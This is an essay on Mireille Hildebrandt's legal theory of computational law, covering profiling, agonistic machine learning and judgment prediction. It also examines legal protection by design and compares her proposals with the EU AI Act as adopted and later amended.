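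A forecast also serves a different purpose from a judgment. Suppose a program estimates that a dismissed worker has a 20% chance of winning her claim. She may have good reason to settle, but the estimate would be a bad reason for the judge to reject the claim, because the failure of similar claims doesn't show that hers is wrong. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment*, connects this difference with speech acts, since a judgment, unlike a forecast, changes what the employer owes the worker. McBride adds that a result without reasons leaves the losing side nothing to challenge on appeal and gives others no guidance on how to behave.

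Defenders of prediction reply that a judge's published reasons may not be the real ones. A Wisconsin assistant attorney general, defending secret sentencing algorithms, said of the judge's head that "it's a black box, too". Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges have to explain important decisions and that people can question them. This answer holds even if the published reasons aren't the real ones, because an appeal court can still check them against the law and the next litigant can hold the court to them.

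### From profiling to the incomputable self

Hildebrandt worked on the profiling of people before she turned to the prediction of judges. In the 2000s she took part in FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), a European research network, and edited *Profiling the European Citizen* (2008) with the legal scholar Serge Gutwirth. Her contribution examined how profiling affects a person's identity. That concern led her to the idea of the incomputable self, which she set out in the 2019 article. She later condensed the idea into three steps in her *Introductory Address*: what matters is not computable, it can nevertheless be made computable, and this can be done in different ways, which makes a difference.

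A university might use learning analytics, software that analyses the digital traces students leave, to predict which students will drop out. A student's reasons for studying and her determination to continue are not numbers, but the university can produce numbers by counting her logins or recording her marks. Suppose she downloads all the reading on Monday and works offline for the rest of the week. A model based on logins will rate her as a risk and a model based on marks may not, so whether a tutor phones her depends on which model the university uses.

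Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that a person's own point of view cannot be turned into data without becoming somebody else's view of that person. She takes this idea from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the "I" that acts from the "me" that appears when I look at myself. Every attempt to describe the "I" produces another "me". Computer scientists use "incomputable" differently, for problems that no single algorithm can always answer correctly.

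She draws just as much on Helmuth Plessner, a German biologist and philosopher. Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, explains his idea that humans occupy an "ex-centric" position. People see themselves by imagining how others see them, so they never fully coincide with themselves. This can be painful, but she thinks it also makes creativity possible. A student who learns that her university has rated her a likely dropout can believe the rating, resent it or try to prove it wrong, and the university can't tell from her login records which she will do.

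Hildebrandt concludes that machines lack this position because they only execute code. That conclusion is less secure than her account of people, because describing how a machine executes code doesn't settle whether the whole system can represent how others see it, any more than describing nerve cells settles the question for humans. Her argument about profiling doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only that people can respond to their profiles.

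She also argues that a wrong profile can shape somebody's life as much as a correct one, because organisations that believe it rearrange that person's surroundings. If the university stops offering advanced courses to students with high risk scores, some of them may leave for that reason, and the prediction will seem to have come true. She fears that constant feedback of this kind will shrink people's inner lives as they learn to think of themselves in the system's terms. This prediction would need evidence from psychology as well as philosophy.

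This is why she finds existing technical protections for privacy too narrow. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one person's data can affect a published statistic, so outsiders can't easily work out who is in the data. In *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, a talk to computer scientists, Hildebrandt (2019) granted that this reduces the risk of identification but objected that it leaves individuals as open to manipulation as before. The university could learn from anonymous statistics that students who log in rarely tend to leave, and then apply that pattern to the student.

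### Rival models of the same person

Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic machine learning" (from the Greek word for a contest) rather than a ban. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore other ways of turning the same person or event into data, and make those alternatives available. She contrasts this with "agnostic" machine learning, the belief that an algorithm has no preconceptions of its own.

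Tom Mitchell, whose textbook she follows closely, shows why that belief is mistaken. A program that assumes nothing about the pattern it is looking for has no basis for classifying a case it hasn't seen. Somebody therefore has to choose the task, the data and the measure of success. Hildebrandt compares this with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that readers need some prejudice to begin understanding a text. In both cases, the important thing is whether people are willing to question their starting point.

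Two of her examples show how much depends on these choices. In the first, researchers trained an algorithm to help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to send to hospital. It was accurate on the data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that this was backwards and rejected it. They routinely sent such patients to hospital, where treatment may have kept more of them alive. The data recorded how patients fared after treatment, but the doctors needed to know the risk without it.

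The second is COMPAS, software that scores the risk that American defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Hildebrandt traces this to the research design, since nobody had tasked the system with correcting that imbalance. Correcting it is also complicated, because definitions of fairness can conflict.

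Rival models could expose such problems before anyone relies on a system. At the university, one team might predict who will drop out and another who would benefit from a tutor's call. A student who has already accepted a job elsewhere would score high on the first model and low on the second. But rival models won't help much if they all learn from the same faulty records. Someone also has to pay for the models and decide which one to use, and if the university does both, it sets the terms of the comparison. Agonistic machine learning therefore needs an institution that affected people can turn to.

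The third step of her argument, that people can be modelled in different ways, supports this proposal better than the claim that the self is incomputable. Even someone who believes science could in principle describe a person completely can accept that a university's dropout model is one of many possible models, built for the university's purposes.

### Comparing the claims with the evidence

Her team applied a similar scepticism to legal software in the *Typology of Legal Technologies* (2022), an online resource by eleven lawyers and computer scientists. They picked 30 examples, including research papers, datasets and commercial products, to represent different types of technology. Hildebrandt (2023) explains in *AI for Cyberjustice* that they recorded each one's developer, intended jurisdiction and claimed benefits, then looked for evidence to support the claims.

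She breaks such claims into steps. A court's goal may be to do justice. Developers turn this into the requirement to treat like cases alike, then into a specification such as "select relevant features", and finally into code. Tests can verify that the code meets the specification, but even a high accuracy score doesn't establish that the specification serves justice.

Suppliers' advertising could go far beyond the evidence. COHUBICOL quotes IBM's claim that ROSS, a legal research tool, "reads through the entire body of law" before it answers. McBride, who co-wrote the Typology, cites another company's claim that its software understands contracts "just as humans do". She found that some suppliers encouraged lawyers to rely on their products while warning of the products' limitations in the contract terms. Judgment prediction systems with reported accuracy above 90% typically scored rather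 lower in properly designed experiments. Commercial search engines for case law also gave very different results from one another, which supports Hildebrandt's third step. Two lawyers researching the same point may form different impressions of the law because they subscribe to different services.

### Language models and the authority to decide

McBride wrote her chapter just after GPT-4 was released in 2023. The model had passed the American bar exam, but she noted that it did worse on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions. She also cited poor results on tasks that require reasoning by analogy, and considered the lack of legally relevant justifications a major obstacle to using such systems in court. Current models write long opinions that apply rules to facts and give reasons, so an argument that relies on models being unable to do this has lost most of its force.

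Her second argument is that text resembling legal reasoning is no evidence of reasoning, because the model only associates words statistically. More capable models don't directly refute this. But the argument has limited practical importance, because a reader can check whether a legal argument follows from the statute without knowing how the writer arrived at it. The harder problem is whether anyone will check. In a 2017 review of *Law As Computation* for Jotwell, a journal of short reviews by legal scholars, Daithí Mac Síthigh highlighted Hildebrandt's worry that lawyers who leave their work to machines will lose the skill to verify it. Better models could make this worse, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

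Hildebrandt accepted in 2023 that language models might contribute to legal research, provided users could trace the source of an answer and check its references. She wants "distant reading" by software to prepare lawyers for close reading of the texts. But she maintained that computers cannot solve legal problems, because deciding which norm applies and what it means takes judgement.

Aidid and Alarie reject this way of thinking in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), where they look forward to a legal order in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. According to Markou, they class Hildebrandt with critics who believe that law has an unquantifiable essence. They reply that computational law works from established rules and facts, as any lawyer does. They add that uncertainty favours the powerful, and that human judges already produce predictable injustices, particularly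 for women and people of colour.

The charge of essentialism is only partly fair. In 2019 Hildebrandt denied that people have "a tiny incomputable essence" surrounded by parts that a machine can calculate. But in 2023 she called law and the rule of law "fundamentally incomputable", and critics can reply that computers may yet be able to compute them. The point about injustice is stronger, because comparing real machines with ideal judges does not defend human judgement.

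Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues that if an AI judge's opinions reliably persuade a panel of human evaluators, it shouldn't matter how the system produces them. McBride grants, for the sake of argument, that the results and the reasons are good, but replies that people who no longer judge cases would lose the ability to tell good judging from bad, and so could not hold the system to account. This is partly a prediction about skills, and Volokh's evaluators might keep theirs through practice. She also objects that people would give up one of the checks on arbitrary power. Whoever develops the system would decide which version of the law it communicates, and the quality of its opinions doesn't give the developer a right to that power.

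Markou goes further and argues that people should refuse the legal singularity even if it works exactly as promised. He thinks discretion would remain but move into the choice of training data, thresholds and exceptions, where the public has less access to it than in a courtroom. He concludes that the result would no longer be law. Supporters could answer that they would accept a fairer institution even if it isn't called law, so his point about where discretion goes is the stronger argument.

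A change in institutions might answer that point, but improvements in AI do not. If claimants could always take a machine's decision to a human court that considered the case afresh, the developer would no longer have the last word on the law. The court would still have to be willing to disagree with a system that was usually right.

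## Legal protection by design and her proposals for the EU AI Act

A right to challenge a machine's decision in court is little use to people who don't know a machine was involved or can't find out what it did. Hildebrandt therefore wants legislation that requires developers to build computer systems whose decisions people can contest. She calls this legal protection by design, and she had been working on the idea for more than a decade when the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

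### From ambient law to data protection by design

Legal protection by design began as "ambient law". In the 2000s engineers were promising "ambient intelligence", meaning homes and offices whose sensors and software would adapt to people before they asked. Hildebrandt wrote about a corresponding form of law in 2008 and developed it with Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law professor, in a 2010 article for the *Modern Law Review*. They argued that data protection law guards people against misuse of their own data but does much less about profiles built from other people's data. Suppose a heating system detects that a resident now stays home on weekdays, infers that she has lost her job and reports this to a lender. She may have consented to every sensor without knowing how a lender would interpret the pattern. Hildebrandt and Koops wanted legal norms built into the environment's technology, with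 tools that would show her which profiles it applies to her.

In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt summarises the answer she and Tielemans worked out in 2013 to the common objection that legislation should be technology-neutral. Legislators want neutrality to avoid hindering innovation, to keep statutes from going out of date, and to stop a new technology from eroding a right as a side effect. The last aim may call for a rule about one particular technology. For example, nobody can read a sealed letter without opening the envelope, but an ordinary email has no envelope, so a legislature may have to mention encryption to keep the right to secrecy as strong as it was.

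Hildebrandt regards Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as an example of legal protection by design. The article requires organisations to build safeguards into their processing of personal data from the start, and by default to use only the data needed for each purpose. But the duty falls on the organisation that uses the software, and a small housing association, for example, can hardly redesign software it bought. The AI Act goes further here because it puts most duties on the provider that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

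### Legal by design

Hildebrandt contrasts her idea with "legal by design", which means building a system to comply with a rule automatically. She mainly criticizes a 2015 article by Paul Lippe, Daniel Martin Katz and Dan Jackson about banks that could no longer keep track of the regulations they had to follow. Their method splits a large legal project into small tasks for many attorneys and combines the answers. A bank would collect all its contracts, identify the other party to each, model the risk that this party fails, and turn every contract into a data object. Managers could then ask how much the bank stood to lose in various scenarios.

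Hildebrandt found no independent evidence that the method worked. She also asked how auditors could check its output if the rules were too complex for any human auditor, as the method's supporters claimed. Auditors could still read a random sample of contracts, which weakens this objection. Her stronger objection is that the article treats financial regulation as a matter between businesses. The rules also exist to protect people who never signed any of the contracts, and a bank could put those people at risk even while documenting perfect compliance.

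The proposal is also an odd example of legal by design, since a searchable archive of contracts doesn't comply with anything by itself. Hildebrandt admitted she couldn't see why it should be called that. Self-executing contracts fit her definition better.

Hildebrandt calls legal by design an oxymoron because she holds, as Brownsword does, that a norm nobody can disobey is not law. But legal protection by design can also remove choices. For example, software that deletes job applications after the legal time limit protects applicants by enforcing a rule automatically. Both approaches can use the same technique, but legal by design starts from a rule and translates it into code, while Hildebrandt starts by asking how a system affects people's rights. She also wants people to be able to resist the result, so an employer who needs an old application for a pending lawsuit should be able to argue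 for keeping it.

### Her minimum and what engineers can build

Hildebrandt sets a minimum for automated decisions. People need an effective appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic and a legal justification from whoever uses the system, and an independent court must hear claims that someone has violated these rights. She insists that an explanation of the software does not justify the decision. For the Swedish jobseeker with the paper form, an accurate explanation would be that the database held no report from him at the deadline, but that is not a legal ground for a sanction.

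She traces these rights to the GDPR, whose Article 22 in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted these provisions broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The score has no legal force, so its influence on the lender's decision is what Hildebrandt calls an effect on legal effect. In 2025 the court ruled for an Austrian customer who had been unable to get a phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedures and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation.

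Engineers can build parts of the minimum without much difficulty. They can design a system to keep logs, delay a sanction until somebody has read the objection, and show on the notice where to appeal. They can't ensure that the official who reads the appeal has the time and authority to change the outcome. Hildebrandt says that nobody can build all these principles into systems in a straightforward, scalable way. Each context needs its own design that accounts for vulnerable groups and for who bears new risks. Designing for each context is expensive and undercuts a main reason for buying software, which is to use the same product everywhere.

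COHUBICOL planned to study such designs through thought experiments, without building applications of computational law. One idea was legal prediction software that runs several algorithms on the same cases and shows lawyers where the results differ. This would apply her idea of agonistic machine learning to legal practice, but it leaves open how much the software would cost and whether busy lawyers would look at more than one result.

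Laurence Diver's work on "digisprudence" offers a way to avoid some of the cost. He asks what any code must give people before it can legitimately govern their behaviour. They should be able to find out where it came from, what it is for and how it operates, and they need some choice, some delay before it acts and a way to contest it. He also suggests treating the law as one of a technology's users. A sealed device that keeps no logs, for example, may suit its buyer but give a court nothing to examine. A general list like Diver's could set minimum requirements for all systems, with tailored work reserved for areas like welfare and policing.

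### Law, ethics and liability

Many companies and public bodies have responded to worries about AI with codes of ethics. Hildebrandt prefers legislation because elected legislatures enact it and courts can enforce it. In her textbook, she also argues that a firm that spends money on testing for discrimination may lose business to one that doesn't, and that a law requiring both to test removes this disadvantage. This is why she wants protection by design to be a legal duty rather than a selling point. Ethics is still needed, since somebody has to decide what to do before a law exists.

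Legal duties also require someone who can be held responsible. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), Koops, Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle considered whether software agents should have legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, which companies already have. They thought existing law could cope for the time being, but expected that sooner or later limited personhood combined with strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, would probably be a good solution. Full personhood would have to wait until machines were much more autonomous. Even limited personhood has a practical problem, because a program can pay damages only if someone funds or insures it. Otherwise, the victim has a claim but can't collect any money, and the developer isn't liable.

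Europe has so far kept liability with people and companies, but the rules have gaps. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove fault. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a benefit that an agency wrongly withheld.

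### Her commentary on the draft AI Act

In *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, Hildebrandt (2021) called her first impression of the draft "one of awe". The draft banned a few practices, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" systems and required transparency from some other systems. She liked that it built on existing product safety law and regulated AI systems, not "AI" in the abstract. Before selling high-risk systems, providers would have to show that the systems worked and anticipate foreseeable misuse.

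She also welcomed the broad definition of an AI system, which covered both data-driven and code-driven techniques. The definition in the final text, Regulation 2024/1689 (European Parliament and Council, 2024), is narrower. The recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The Swedish software that sent a notice whenever a report was missing would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although Hildebrandt's work on code-driven law is about this kind of system.

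She first objected that the proposed bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities applied only if an individual suffered physical or psychological harm. She argued that such harm is almost impossible to prove, and that manipulation can damage democratic debate even when no injured person can be identified. Strict liability could ease the problem of proof, but private lawsuits can't repair damage to democracy. The adopted Article 5 addresses her concern about proof better than her concern about democracy. It covers groups as well as individuals and includes harm that is reasonably likely, but the harm must be "significant".

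The draft Act banned only governments from social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result. Hildebrandt asked why data brokers and platforms should be free to do it. The adopted ban applies to private bodies as well as public ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so she got the change she wanted. In another part of the series, from early 2026, the Forum noted that nobody had yet announced any enforcement of the Act's bans, which had been enforceable since August 2025.

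The Act matches Hildebrandt's proposals on biometric systems only in part. She wanted emotion recognition banned with narrow exceptions, or at least classed as high-risk. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes most other uses as high-risk. She also objected to letting police use live facial recognition to find suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of as little as three years. The Act raises this threshold to four years and adds a list of eligible offences. She proposed banning private companies from using the technology in public places, which the Act doesn't do.

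Some of her smaller suggestions closely match the final wording. She thought it "over the top" to demand data that are "free of errors and complete", and Article 10 now requires this only "to the best extent possible". The draft required human overseers to "fully understand" a system, which she considered impossible when even its developers might not. She proposed "relevant understanding", and Article 14 now refers to properly understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations". Many others commented on the draft, so her commentary may not have caused the changes.

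### Who checks the systems, and which ones

Hildebrandt did not trust companies to assess their own products. She wanted independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights to examine every high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and policing. Since few bodies had this expertise, she suggested giving them three years to develop it. Article 43 mostly does not require such outside assessment. Providers in every area except biometrics assess their own systems, and biometric providers can too if they follow the official standards. The Commission may extend outside assessment later.

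She also found the list arbitrary and wanted to add several areas, including insurance, housing and energy use. The adopted Act includes life and health insurance. She wanted every system intended to research, apply or decide the law to count as high-risk, including tools for attorneys and public officials, because such tools can change legal protection long before a case reaches a judge. The adopted Annex III covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A separate entry covers decisions on public benefits, but the list does not include attorneys' research software.

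Her version would have brought scientific testing to products whose suppliers, her team's Typology found, often made claims without evidence. It would also have raised costs for a legal aid charity that offers tenants a free tool for drafting objections, which might have made it harder for the people she wants to protect to object. Since 2021, lawyers have also come to use general-purpose language models often, and a test based on a system's intended purpose could miss a model that its provider sells for general use.

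### Why 99% accuracy can mean 9% precision

Hildebrandt asked for precision and recall to be reported for high-risk systems, as well as accuracy, because those two measures matter more to the people affected. When a system searches for certain people, recall is the share of them it finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are correct.

The following figures are an illustration and not Hildebrandt's own. A camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are wanted by the police. It has 99% recall, so it finds 99 of them. It also has a false alarm rate of 1%, so it wrongly matches 999 of the 99,900 others. Its precision is

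99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The system classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, so it is 99% accurate, yet about ten of every eleven people it flags are innocent. A camera that never flagged anyone would be even more accurate, at 99.9%.

Under Article 15, providers must state a system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in its instructions for use, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a page on the Commission's information site. The article doesn't name precision or recall, so whether providers must report them depends on whether they count as relevant. One reason not to prescribe a single precision figure for every product is that precision depends partly on where the police put the camera. If 1,000 of the passers-by were wanted instead of 100, the same camera would have a precision of 50%. A provider can measure recall and the false alarm rate in advance, but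 her demand would work best if the police also had to report precision from actual use.

### The rights she proposed

The draft AI Act gave no new rights to people affected by AI systems. Hildebrandt proposed four: a right not to be subject to banned practices; a right to object to decisions by high-risk systems; a right to seek a court injunction in either case, personally or through an organisation; and a right for specialised organisations to sue in their own name.

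The adopted Act contains something weaker. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, which is a regulator rather than a court. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

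But the Act includes no general right to object. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The closest match to Hildebrandt's fourth right is an amendment that brings the Act under the EU's rules on collective consumer actions. Consumer groups can use these rules to seek injunctions against businesses, but the rules don't help a jobseeker in a dispute with a public agency.

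### Too little regulation or too much

Hildebrandt warned that the Act could reduce protection. Citing the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, she noted that an EU regulation of this type can prevent member states from setting stricter rules. If a harmful system is missing from the lists, the Act may in effect allow it across the Union.

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues by contrast that important parts of the Act regulate more than the risks justify. In his view, set out in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper that had industry funding, legislators did not weigh risks against benefits and relied too little on evidence in choosing the high-risk categories. Hildebrandt also called the choice of categories arbitrary, but she concluded that the list was too short. Better evidence about which systems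 harm people could settle only part of this disagreement, because Hildebrandt also wants to protect the ability to contest a decision, and people can lose that without suffering any harm that a study would record.

Legislators have since moved partly towards Ebers's position. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The changes don't all favour industry. According to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood* (2026), a guide from a Belgian research centre, the amendment also bans systems that can generate intimate images of people without their consent. It lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such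 as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias.

The number of systems covered by the high-risk rules also depends on how the Act is interpreted. The European Commission gives its interpretation in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding, and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. This point is close to Hildebrandt's concern with tools that only advise.

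Hildebrandt's three questions about innovations, from the 2026 interview that Baijens introduced, also apply to the delay. The delay solves a problem for companies and public agencies by giving them sixteen more months to prepare. It does not help a job applicant whom a badly tested system rejects in the meantime. It may also create a problem for regulators, who in December 2027 will have to deal with systems that employers have already built their procedures around.
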